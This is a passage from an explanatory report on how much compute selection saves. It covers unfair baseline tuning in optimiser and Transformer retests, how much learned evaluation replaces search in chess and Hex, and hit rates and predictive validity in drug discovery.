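Small differences in tuning can look like large savings in compute, because a language model's loss (its prediction error) falls very slowly as compute grows. A 2% change in the loss can correspond to a 40% change in the estimated compute (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*).

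*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examines optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its weights. Many papers on new optimisers compared them with the standard one, AdamW, run with a training recipe borrowed from GPT-3. Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the learning rate in that recipe and trained a model of 100 million parameters up to twice as fast. Earlier work had claimed a twofold speedup for eight of the ten new optimisers the paper lists, so a badly tuned baseline could account for the whole gain.

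Running both methods with the same settings doesn't make the comparison fair either, because even similar methods can need very different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the weights, is about 0.1 for AdamW but 0.6 for a similar optimiser called Lion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune before they treat AdamW as a strong baseline. Testing every combination of just three values for each would take 19,683 runs, so every comparison relies on a shortcut.

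### Retests of architectures

Researchers had proposed many versions of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them. In an early retest, *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) found that most versions reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none consistently beat the original.

In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested changes to the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. They trained every variant with the same settings and gave most of them about as many parameters or operations as a standard 223-million-parameter model. Of the 51 variants in their main comparison, 15 ended with a lower loss than the standard model. Five of these were versions of one idea, a gated activation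 function, and four others had far more parameters or ran much more slowly.

Several of the winning techniques also came from the same codebase the team used for its tests, which suggests that gains can depend on details of the code. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its implementations, and the six who replied confirmed they were correct.

Fixed settings may favour the standard model, so the team tried 25 configurations of one variant, the Universal Transformer. Only two did better than the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard model's 2.182. Tuning might have closed the gap for other variants.

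### Retests of optimisers

Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, with equal care. They varied one setting at a time over a grid of values, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated the process until no change did. They did this for several model sizes and amounts of data, then used the results to predict good settings for 1.2-billion-parameter models.

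None of the new optimisers was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. The speedup from Muon, the optimiser from the NanoGPT speedrun, fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, and the model it trained did no better on ten benchmarks than one trained with AdamW. The SOAP paper, which had tuned its baseline separately, reported a speedup of 1.4 times, the claim closest to the retest's result.

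Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models of up to 720 million parameters for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*. AdEMAMix and MARS did best at the largest size, whereas Wen, Hall and colleagues found Muon better than MARS. Wen, Hall and colleagues attributed the disagreement mostly to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. This is plausible, because MARS did poorly with small batches and came second with large ones in Semenov and colleagues' own tests. An optimiser can therefore work in one lab and fail in another even if neither lab makes a mistake.

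Qiu and colleagues dispute the finding that Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. They tuned each optimiser on a model of 190 million parameters, then adjusted its settings for larger models using rules they worked out for that optimiser. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo all stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly vanished. When they adjusted Muon's settings using a rule that suits AdamW, Muon's speedup at the largest size was less than 1.1 times.

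A retest can also be unfair to the new method. Wen, Hall and colleagues predicted the settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model and checked them with a full search only for AdamW. If the predictions were slightly worse for Muon, the retest would have understated Muon's advantage.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy called Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while plain Muon was again only 1.1 times as fast. But the method is new, and its inventors ran these tests themselves. On a public version of the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already tuned Muon, adding Hyperball left the step count at 3,325 and lowered the final loss only slightly.

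*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) gives the clearest recent example of a gain that mostly disappears under fair tuning. It compares ordinary Muon with a variant that weakens the weight decay as training proceeds. When both used the same settings, the variant reached the same loss with 1.52 times less compute. That difference was 35 times the noise between seeds, so repeating the runs would only have confirmed it. After Xin tuned both methods, the factor fell to 1.03.

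The small gain that remained was probably real, since the variant did better with all four pairs of seeds. The share of the original gap that remained after tuning rose with model size, from 10% at 1.9 million active parameters to 21% at 15 million. But these models are tiny, and Xin used only one seed for the larger ones.

The table collects the speedups. The first three rows compare the same two optimisers at different sizes.

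| Comparison | Parameters | Speedup as first claimed or measured | Speedup after tuning both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon against AdamW, Wen, Hall and colleagues | 130 million | 2 | up to 1.4 |
| Muon against AdamW, Wen, Hall and colleagues | 300 to 520 million | 2 | about 1.3 |
| Muon against AdamW, Wen, Hall and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 2 | about 1.1 |
| Muon against AdamW, Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | 2 | about 1.4 |
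| Muon with weakening weight decay against ordinary Muon, Xin | 1.9 million active | 1.52 | 1.03 |

Some gains remain after fair tuning. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) compares optimisers for models that generate data by gradually removing noise. Muon was clearly better than an equally well-tuned AdamW on one of the four tasks. On another task the gains over AdamW were tiny, and on the other two no optimiser beat it.

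AI agents also make improvements that go beyond tuning. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) gave an agent 12 hours on eight chips to improve models for scientific tasks, then repeated the experiment with the agent allowed only to tune settings. Tuning alone recovered a small part of the gains, but half of the 20 starting models were already tuned. On one benchmark, the unrestricted agent gained nearly 11 times as much as the tuning-only agent because it replaced the core of the model with a different network.

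### What share of ideas work

The best recent estimate of how often changes to the Transformer work comes from Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with each of 19 published changes, using the same settings throughout, and compared the average scores on 12 benchmarks. To measure the noise, they trained the unchanged model with three seeds.

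Six of the 19 changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline. Testing that many changes makes it more likely that some will look better by chance, and after the team corrected for this, only two still counted as improvements. One of these then failed to train at 3 billion parameters with all three seeds. The success rate is therefore 32%, 11% or 5%, depending on the standard.

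The loosest standard is weaker than it looks, because three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a useless change would land at least two estimated standard deviations above or below the baseline about 22% of the time, instead of the usual 5%. If none of the 19 changes had any effect, about two would have looked like improvements.

However, the strictest standard probably rejects some good ideas. The team trained seven other promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline by at least 0.9 percentage points. The team compared them with a single baseline run, so bad luck in that run would make all seven look better. But the gains were more than four times the noise at the smaller size, so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

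Here are these figures next to those for two AI agents described earlier.

| Candidates | What counts as a success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 Transformer variants, Narang and colleagues | Lower final loss than the standard model | 15 | 29% |
| 19 published changes, Zhao and colleagues | Two standard deviations above the baseline | 6 | 32% |
| The same 19 changes | Still significant after correction | 2 | 11% |
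| The same 19 changes | Also trains at 3 billion parameters | 1 | 5% |
| 700 experiments by Karpathy's agent | Improvement found by the agent | 20 | 3% |
| About 90 screening experiments by Kimi K3 | Confirmed speedrun record | 19 | 21% |

These rates measure different things. The Transformer changes had already done well in their inventors' tests, so the rate for untested ideas is probably lower. However, neither team tuned the settings for each change, which could make the rates too low. The agents' rates depend heavily on how good the starting recipe was.

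Whether an idea seems to work also depends on the measure. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the usual attention formula with a simpler one called sigmoid attention, the loss rose by only 2.4%, but the average benchmark score fell by 16 percentage points. A lab that looked only at the loss would have thought the simpler formula was almost as good.

### How many apparent wins are real

When few ideas work, even a good test produces many false wins. Take the same test as in the earlier screening example, which passes 80% of the good ideas (its power) and 5% of the useless ones (its false-positive rate). If 5% of 1,000 ideas work, 40 good ideas and about 48 useless ones pass, so only 46% of the apparent wins are real. In general, if a share p of ideas work,

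share of wins that are real = power × p / (power × p + false-positive rate × (1 − p))

The lab can fix most of this by retesting the winners with fresh seeds. In the example, that adds only 88 tests to the first 1,000.

| Share of ideas that work | Wins that are real after one test | After a second, independent test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 72% |
| 5% | 46% | 93% |
| 20% | 80% | 98% |

When a test has low power, a smaller share of the wins are real. If 5% of ideas work and the lab runs so few repeats that it detects only 20% of the good ones, 17% of its wins would be real after one test.

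The number of wins is weak evidence on its own. At a 5% false-positive rate, 700 useless experiments would produce 35 wins, more than the 20 improvements that Karpathy's agent found. At least some of the 20 were real, because together they also sped up training of a larger model.

However, repeating a test only guards against wins that come from luck. Suppose that unequal tuning makes a fifth of the useless ideas win every time. Then 190 useless ideas pass because of tuning and another 38 by luck, so only 15% of the wins are real. A second test removes nearly all of the 38 but none of the 190, and it also loses a few good ideas, so the share of real wins is still only about 14%. Only tuning the baseline properly would help, and that takes far more compute than a few extra seeds. Semenov and colleagues used roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 3,000 for each optimiser.

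### Where the large efficiency gains came from

If most ideas fail and most of the rest help only a little, it's puzzling that AI training has become so much more efficient. Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about 10 each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50. At a factor of 10 a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out nearly six years earlier and has a fairly similar design.

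One explanation is that a few changes become more valuable as training runs grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that Transformers replaced. According to Epoch AI's account, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. At that rate, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6. Extending the trends to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

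The study attributes 88% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If the total gain is a factor of 20,000, these two changes account for a factor of about 6,000, and everything else for a factor of about 3.

This evidence is suggestive but far from conclusive. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 operations, so the estimate assumes the trend continues for another six orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted several formulas to data on existing models and found that changes in how performance scales had contributed very little, although there is not much such data.

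*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because compute was growing and they were looking for them. In that case, researchers with a fixed stock of chips might look for and find different ideas.

Better data probably explains another large part of the gains. Labs now filter their training text heavily and write some of it with AI models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train, not counting the compute for the larger model itself. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities improved over a recent year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does. But some estimates that tried to exclude distilled models and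 synthetic data still found very fast progress.

If a few changes account for most of the progress, a lab mainly needs to find those, but small tests may not reveal which ones they are. For the seven changes that Zhao and colleagues successfully retested at 3 billion parameters, the ranking by gain at 1.2 billion did not predict the ranking at 3 billion. The change with the second-smallest gain at 1.2 billion had the largest at 3 billion.

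### What this does to selection

When few ideas work, better selection can save a lot of compute, even though confirming that an idea works takes a lot of compute itself. A fair test of one optimiser took about ten times as much compute as Hugging Face's standard small test. At that ratio, perfect selection would cut compute per insight by a factor of 2.7 if 5% of ideas work, and by a factor of 10 if 1% do.

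False wins make it harder to learn which experiments to choose. Suppose that 10% of one type of idea works and 2% of another. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the two types win 12.5% and 6.5% of their tests. Someone who learned from this record would think the first type was about twice as promising, when it is five times as promising. If unequal tuning also makes a fifth of the useless ideas win every time, the types win about 30% and 25% of their tests, so they look almost equally promising.

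The published record is even worse, because it leaves out most of the failures. A large lab that keeps the results of all its runs avoids that problem, but its logs would still contain false wins if its researchers tuned their favourite ideas more thoroughly than the baseline. The logs would also contain false failures, as when Muon's advantage vanished because Qiu and colleagues used the wrong settings.

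Retests correct such errors slowly. Two teams that tuned their baselines carefully still disagree about whether Muon is 1.1 or 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at about a billion parameters. A system learning from their results would have to work out which to trust.

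## Learned evaluation and search in chess, Go and other games

Board games avoid most of these problems because the rules determine who won and a program can play against itself as often as its computers allow. In 2017 the program AlphaZero learned from such games to judge chess positions so well that it beat a champion chess program while examining almost a thousand times fewer positions. This is the most striking example of learned judgement replacing search, though the learning took a lot of compute.

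### How chess programs search

A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, and each leads to a position with about 30 replies. These branching possibilities form the game tree. If a program looks six moves ahead, three by each side, it reaches about 30^6 (729 million) positions. It can't search to the end of the game, so it stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function, which estimates from the position alone how well each side is doing. It then works backwards through the tree, assuming each side always chooses its best move.

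Alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip much of the tree without changing the answer. Suppose White has found a move that keeps the game level. If Black can answer White's next candidate by winning the queen for nothing, the program can reject that candidate without examining Black's other replies. The program skips the most when it tries the best moves first. With perfect ordering, a six-move search reaches only about 54,000 final positions instead of 729 million, which is a 13,500-fold saving, and an eight-move search gives a 405,000-fold saving. The saving from good guesses about which move to try first therefore grows as the search gets deeper.

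Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, examined an average of 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. Its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), say in *Deep Blue* that after an earlier version lost to Kasparov in 1996, they considered the search good enough and spent the vast majority of their time on the evaluation function. They expanded it from about 6,400 handcrafted features to over 8,000, such as king safety and trapped pieces. They also more than doubled the number of chess chips, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from better evaluation.

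### How AlphaZero decides what to examine

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind built, uses a neural network instead of handcrafted features. The network's value output estimates the result of the game, and its policy output gives each legal move a probability of being the right one.

The program builds its tree one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. At every step, the program takes the move with the highest value of

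Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far after that move, and P is the policy's probability for it. N is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n is the number that took this move, and c sets how much the program explores. The second term favours moves that have a high probability under the policy and that the program has rarely tried. If all moves turn out equally good, the program divides its simulations roughly in proportion to the policy's probabilities. Out of 800 simulations, a move with a probability of 50% gets about 400, and one with a probability of 1% gets about eight.

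AlphaZero starts with a random network and plays against itself. Training adjusts the network's value output towards the results of the games, and its policy output towards the moves the search favoured. The search usually chooses better moves than the policy alone would, so the policy improves, and a better policy makes the next search more effective. The savings therefore compound, as some people expect them to in research.

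*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 computer chess championship. With one minute per move for each side, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It also beat a champion program at shogi, or Japanese chess, by 90 games to 8 with 2 draws, and an earlier DeepMind program at Go by 60 games to 40.

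| Program | Positions per second | Source of its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 126 million | Handcrafted features |
| Stockfish 8, in the 2017 match | 70 million | Handcrafted features |
| AlphaZero, 2017 | 80,000 | Large neural network |
| Stockfish 18, 2026, on the fastest hardware | over 500 million | Small neural network |

The match may have overstated AlphaZero's advantage, because Stockfish had only 1 GB of memory for storing positions it had already examined. That is little for a program that examines billions per move. But AlphaZero gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time, so its learned evaluation made each additional position more useful.

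### Playing without search

A program can also skip the search and play the move its policy rates highest. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports Elo ratings from a tournament that included such programs. A 400-point Elo lead means an expected score of about 91%. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program based on AlphaZero's methods.

| Program | Policy alone | Network evaluates each legal move | 400 simulations per move |
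|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

Leela's network without search was 515 points stronger than AlphaZero's, a gain about three quarters as large as the one AlphaZero got from 400 simulations. Leela still gained another 566 points from its own search, so the better network provided much of the benefit of AlphaZero's search without making further search useless.

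Ruoss and colleagues also trained a network with 270 million parameters to imitate Stockfish's evaluations. Without search, it reached grandmaster level in fast online games against humans. In the tournament, it was rated 2,299, and the version of Stockfish it had learned from was rated 2,711. At those ratings, the network would be expected to score about 9% against that version of Stockfish.

Later networks need much less compute for the same quality of judgement. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) matched the 270-million-parameter network's strength with 30 times less compute per move. Part of the gain came from letting the network learn how squares relate to each other. For a bishop, for example, a distant square on its diagonal matters more than the square next to it. In a small model, this change improved move prediction slightly more than a doubling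 of the model's size would have.

A good network can also find a defence that a very large search misses. In one game against Stockfish, Leela was losing but built a fortress, a defensive setup that the stronger side can't break. Monroe and Chalmers' largest network gave the only drawing move a probability of 93% in a single evaluation. Stockfish examined 11 billion positions and still rated its position as easily winning, and it kept overestimating its chances for more than 100 moves.

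Such cases are exceptions, and search still adds a great deal to most networks. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) has a rating of 1,658 when it plays from its policy alone and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The gains shrink as search increases, with the last tenfold increase adding 137 points and the earlier ones an average of about 360. A much smaller network, trained to imitate the main one, reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches. The main network did better with 10,000, so at this level the smaller one would need more than ten times as much search to match it.

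### Fast search with learned judgement

Stockfish's developers responded to the new programs by adding a neural network. They couldn't use one as large as AlphaZero's without making the search far slower, so in August 2020 they adopted a small network that runs well on ordinary processors. Because most of the board stays the same after a move, the program recalculates only the parts of the network that the move affects. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a gain of about 90 Elo points over the handcrafted evaluation, measured over 100,000 games.

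Stockfish's small network now learns from Leela's large one. The Stockfish team trained version 18, released in January 2026, on over 100 billion positions that Leela had evaluated. For Stockfish 19, released that September, a strong Leela network rescored hundreds of billions of training positions. Version 19 gained up to 44 points over version 18. Stockfish therefore learns much of how to evaluate positions from a slow network, but can evaluate hundreds of millions of them per second.

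This combination leads the field. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that Stockfish won the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship 59 to 41 in April 2026, its twelfth season title in a row. Leela was the runner-up in most of those finals. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites ratings from the same month of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. But according to *Chessformer* (2026), Leela finished ahead of fields that included Stockfish in several elite tournaments after getting a new network with 191 million parameters.

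### How much search does training replace?

Andy Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and search in Hex. (He is not the economist behind the theorem about record-breaking ideas.) In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Small networks can master the game, so Jones could train many AlphaZero-style players on boards of different sizes with only about 500 GPU-hours.

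On a 9 × 9 board, Jones let the players search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position examined. A player with ten times the training compute could match the original's playing strength with about a fifteenth of the search compute. The table applies this rate to a player that starts with 512 nodes per move and keeps the same network size.

| Training compute | Nodes per move for the same strength |
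|---|---|
| 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 34 |
| 100 | 2 |
| 200 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 1 |

Training can replace search only until one node is left, because the program has to evaluate the current position at least once. More training can still make the player stronger, but it can't reduce the search any further. The saving is therefore capped at a factor of 512, and this cap depends only on the size of the search at the start.

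The search used during training can be fairly small, because it only has to choose somewhat better moves than the policy for the policy to learn from it. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move, and the Leela run that produced Monroe and Chalmers' data used 600. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalyses Jones's results, notes that the Hex players trained with only 64 nodes per move, even when they later played with more.

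The learning builds on itself but doesn't speed up. In Hex, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points until the player approached perfect play, and a player with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar results for Connect Four and Pentago. Each equal gain in strength therefore needs more compute than the last. AlphaZero's progress in chess and Go was very slow late in training, though a poor choice of network size may be part of the reason. If the pattern from Connect Four and Pentago holds for larger games, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) suggests that networks up to 100 times larger would have done better with the same training compute.

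### How many games repay the training?

AlphaZero trained at chess for nine hours. It played 44 million games against itself on 5,000 of Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and updated its network on 64 newer ones. The self-play therefore took 45,000 TPU-hours, enough for about 92 moves per game, counting both sides, at 40 milliseconds per move. With 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero examined roughly 3.2 trillion positions during training.

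Suppose a match game is equally long, with 46 moves per side, and each side thinks for a minute per move. AlphaZero then examines about 220 million positions per game and Stockfish about 193 billion. If we count only positions, AlphaZero's smaller searches make up for its training after about 17 games.

AlphaZero used far more compute per position than Stockfish. By Monroe and Chalmers' figures, one evaluation by AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion arithmetic operations. Stockfish examined about 1.1 million positions per second on each of its 64 processor threads, which leaves roughly 3,000 clock cycles per position on a typical processor. AlphaZero probably did over a hundred times as much arithmetic per move as Stockfish, even though it examined only 1/875 as many positions. Measured in arithmetic, later games never make up for the compute used in training, because AlphaZero also uses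 more than Stockfish in every game. The comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaZero, which played better and ran on chips built for this kind of arithmetic.

Replacing search completely can also take a long time to save compute overall. Ruoss and colleagues used 8,864 days of Stockfish's computing time to label their training positions. At 1.5 seconds per move, Stockfish could have played its side of about 11 million games in that time. Their network would have to play at least that many games to save as much computing time as the labels took, and it would still be much weaker than Stockfish.

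Jones's exchange rate shows how quickly further training stops being worthwhile. AlphaZero's self-play took as much compute as its side of about 15,000 match games. If the Hex rate applied to chess, ten times more training would let it play equally well with a fifteenth of the search, and the extra training would pay for itself after about 140,000 games. Another tenfold increase would take about 21 million games to repay, because it would require ten times as much extra compute to save a fifteenth as much per game. (Chess searches are far larger than the ones Jones measured, so the rate may well be different.)

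AI research has an advantage over these games because judging an idea takes very little compute compared with testing it, while AlphaZero's judgement is slow compared with looking at another position. If an AI system spends one GPU-hour thinking about an idea that would take 300 GPU-hours to test, it needs to avoid only one test in 300 to break even, provided it doesn't reject good ideas. Research could therefore benefit from judgement much less impressive than AlphaZero's, as long as acquiring that judgement doesn't take too much compute.

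### How far research resembles a game

AlphaZero was programmed with the exact rules of each game, so it could compute which position would follow any sequence of moves without playing them in a real game. A lab that wants to know what a new training recipe does usually has to train a model with it, which uses the compute it was trying to save. The lab could use an AI system to predict the result instead, but errors in the predictions would misdirect the search.

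On the other hand, AI research is more like a game than most sciences are, because a training run is a computer program that the lab controls completely. Small runs can also roughly simulate large ones, though they are better for ruling ideas out than for ranking the good ones.

Games also have clear outcomes, whereas careful teams can disagree about how much an optimiser helps, as they do about Muon. AlphaZero's feedback was noisy too, which narrows this difference. It learned from the final result of each game, so a terrible move counted as part of a win if the opponent later made a worse one. These errors largely averaged out over millions of games. Noise between random seeds in AI experiments would average out in the same way, but bias from unfair tuning wouldn't. A lab could make its outcomes more like those of a game by tuning every baseline automatically to a fixed standard, at least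 for research with an agreed score.

The amount of practice is the hardest thing to reproduce. A lab that runs 10,000 experiments a year would need 4,400 years to run 44 million, and at 300 GPU-hours each, they would take 13 billion GPU-hours. The result of a practice game also carries more information than the result of an experiment. A program that plays itself always has an equally strong opponent, so if there are no draws, each result carries close to one bit. Testing an idea with a 4% chance of working yields about a quarter of a bit.

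Tiny experiments would make these numbers feasible. The NanoGPT speedrun trains a model in under two minutes on eight GPUs, so 44 million such runs would take about 12 million GPU-hours, which a lab with 100,000 GPUs could supply in five days. This would still require millions of ideas worth testing, and a system trained this way might become excellent at judging tiny models but no others. However, a research system may need far less practice than AlphaZero, which started from random play, because a language model starts with the published literature. Human researchers also become good judges after far fewer experiments.

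Finally, the rules of chess don't change, so old training data can stay useful. Monroe and Chalmers trained their networks on games from an older run and saw no loss of quality in early tests, and Stockfish can keep learning from Leela's evaluations. Some research knowledge, such as how to set a learning rate, should also last. But each successful idea changes the recipe that the next one has to improve, so some of what a lab has learned about which ideas are promising goes out of date.

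Hex gives a rough idea of how much more compute is needed as a problem gets harder. Jones found that each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. At that rate, going from a 9 × 9 board to an 11 × 11 board would take about 49 times as much. The players' methods worked as well on larger boards as on smaller ones, with ten times as much compute still adding about 500 Elo points.

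## Experiments per success in drug and materials discovery

AlphaZero could look ahead because it had the exact rules of each game. Drug and materials researchers have only approximate models of how molecules and crystals behave, which they use to rank candidates before testing them. In this respect, their work resembles AI research more than chess does. The ranking is cheap and costs far less than the test that later shows whether it was right.

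Drug and materials researchers usually report a hit rate, the share of tested candidates that pass. Dividing it by the hit rate for random candidates gives the enrichment. If one in 1,000 random molecules binds to a protein and one in five selected molecules does, the enrichment is 200-fold, and selection has cut the number of tests per hit by the same factor.

### Docking billions of molecules

Most drugs work by binding to a particular protein, called the target. A docking program fits a three-dimensional model of each molecule into a pocket of the protein and scores the fit. Chemists then obtain some of the best-scoring molecules and test whether they bind. According to *vScreenML v2.0*, traditional laboratory screening can typically handle about 2 million molecules, whereas one supplier offers about 29 billion that it can make to order.

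The review *G protein-coupled receptors* describes how Lyu and colleagues docked 138 million molecules against the D4 dopamine receptor, a protein in the brain. Their hit rate was 24% and fell almost steadily as the docking scores got worse, so the scores helped predict which molecules would bind. From this relationship, they estimated that about one molecule in 873 would bind at a concentration of one micromolar or less, which is fairly strong for a first hit. Only 30 of the 81 new types of molecule they found were active below that concentration. If the same proportion applied to all their hits, about 9% of the tested molecules met the standard, roughly 80 times the estimated rate of one in 873. A similar search for molecules that bind to a melatonin receptor had a hit rate of 39% (15 of about 38 molecules).

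Larger libraries seem to give better hits. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, a team docked 7 million molecules and then 2.6 billion against the same protein. The larger search found about 200 times as many high-scoring molecules, and its hits bound more strongly. Some switched the protein on or off at very low concentrations, while none of the hits from the smaller search measurably affected the protein's activity. The team tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search, so the comparison is weak, but *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (2026) cites several other searches that also suggest larger libraries give better hits.

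The saving at this stage therefore depends on how many molecules there are to search, and it may still grow a lot. Chemists can now buy close to 100 billion listed molecules, and they usually look only at the best-scoring 0.01% or 0.001%. A program that predicted which molecules were worth docking might in theory cut the docking work by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. That would save computing time, but chemists would still have to test the selected molecules.

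### From a hit to an approved drug

Chemists modify a hit to bind more strongly to its target, avoid binding to other proteins and survive in the body, and then test it in cells and animals. If it still looks promising, a company tests it in people. Phase I trials mainly check safety and how the body handles the drug, phase II trials look for the first solid evidence that it helps patients, and phase III trials confirm this in larger groups. Only about 10% of the programmes that reach trials end in approval (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024, *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*). For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $671 million for the three phases, including the cost of capital and of failed programmes.

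The early stages of drug research became much more efficient over the second half of the twentieth century. According to Scannell and Bosley, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s. They also report that testing molecules against a protein has become ten times cheaper since the mid-1990s, and that DNA sequencing is more than a billion times faster than in the 1970s.

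Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per approved drug doubled about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, rising nearly 100-fold. This trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) with "Moore" spelled backwards. Drugs that entered trials also became more likely to fail than they had been in the 1970s.

Scannell and Bosley doubt the common explanation that researchers found the easy drugs first. This is partly because the explanation can be circular, since people infer that the remaining drugs are hard to find from the same costs they are trying to explain. The old discoveries may also have been harder than they look now. Another possible cause is that a new drug has to compete with the good, cheap ones already on the market, which makes it less valuable but no harder to find.

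The early savings may still have helped, since costs might have risen even faster without them. But a company that had looked only at its screening costs would have expected drugs to become much cheaper, when in fact their cost rose.

### Why a better test can beat a hundred times more candidates

Scannell and Bosley's own explanation is that the tests got faster but, on average, worse at predicting what happens in people. In the simplest version of their model, every candidate has a test result Y and a true value R, which is how well it would do in patients. Both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is the test's predictive validity. The company keeps the candidates whose result is at least y, and a candidate is good if its true value is at least r. Then

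share of selected candidates that are good = P(Y ≥ y and R ≥ r) / P(Y ≥ y)

If the company screens more candidates and still selects only a few, it can set y higher. The table shows the share of selected candidates that are good when one candidate in 100,000 is good before selection.

| Candidates the company selects | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.45% | 1.0% |
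| Best 1 in 100,000 | 0.36% | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| Best 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 2.0% | 5.4% |

Moving one column to the right usually helps more than moving one row down, which takes ten times as many candidates. If a company screens a hundred times as many molecules but the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.4, its share of good ones drops from 1.0% to 0.65%.

This follows from the breeders' formula, because the average true value of the selected candidates is their average test result multiplied by the correlation between test results and true values. The average test result is 3.96 standard deviations above the mean for the top 1 in 10,000 candidates and only 4.95 for the top 1 in a million. At a correlation of 0.4, screening 100 times as many candidates raises the average true value from 1.58 to 1.98. Raising the correlation to 0.5 has the same effect without screening more candidates.

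Repeating a test doesn't raise its predictive validity, because Scannell and Bosley define it as the correlation that would remain if the measurements had no noise. A mouse may respond to a drug the same way every time and still respond differently from a person. Managers find it much easier to aim for speed than for predictive validity, because everyone notices a machine that is ten times faster, but few researchers would notice a change of 0.1 in validity.

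Companies can also combine several tests, but this only partly makes up for poor ones. In one set of simulations, a tenth of the candidates were good and each test passed a tenth of all candidates. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for every good one it found. Two tests with correlations of 0.7 needed 33, and three with correlations of 0.6 needed 70. Good candidates also made up a larger share of the single test's selections than of either combination's. Adding a second test can even make the selection worse if it agrees closely with the first but predicts results in patients poorly.

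Scannell and Bosley suggest that Eroom's law arises because researchers stop needing their best tests. If an animal model predicts human results well, researchers use it to find effective drugs, and the disease then needs less research. They move on to diseases for which the models are poor, and keep using these models because they have nothing better. During the most productive decades, doctors also tried compounds directly in patients. They could test very few this way, but the results were highly relevant to other patients.

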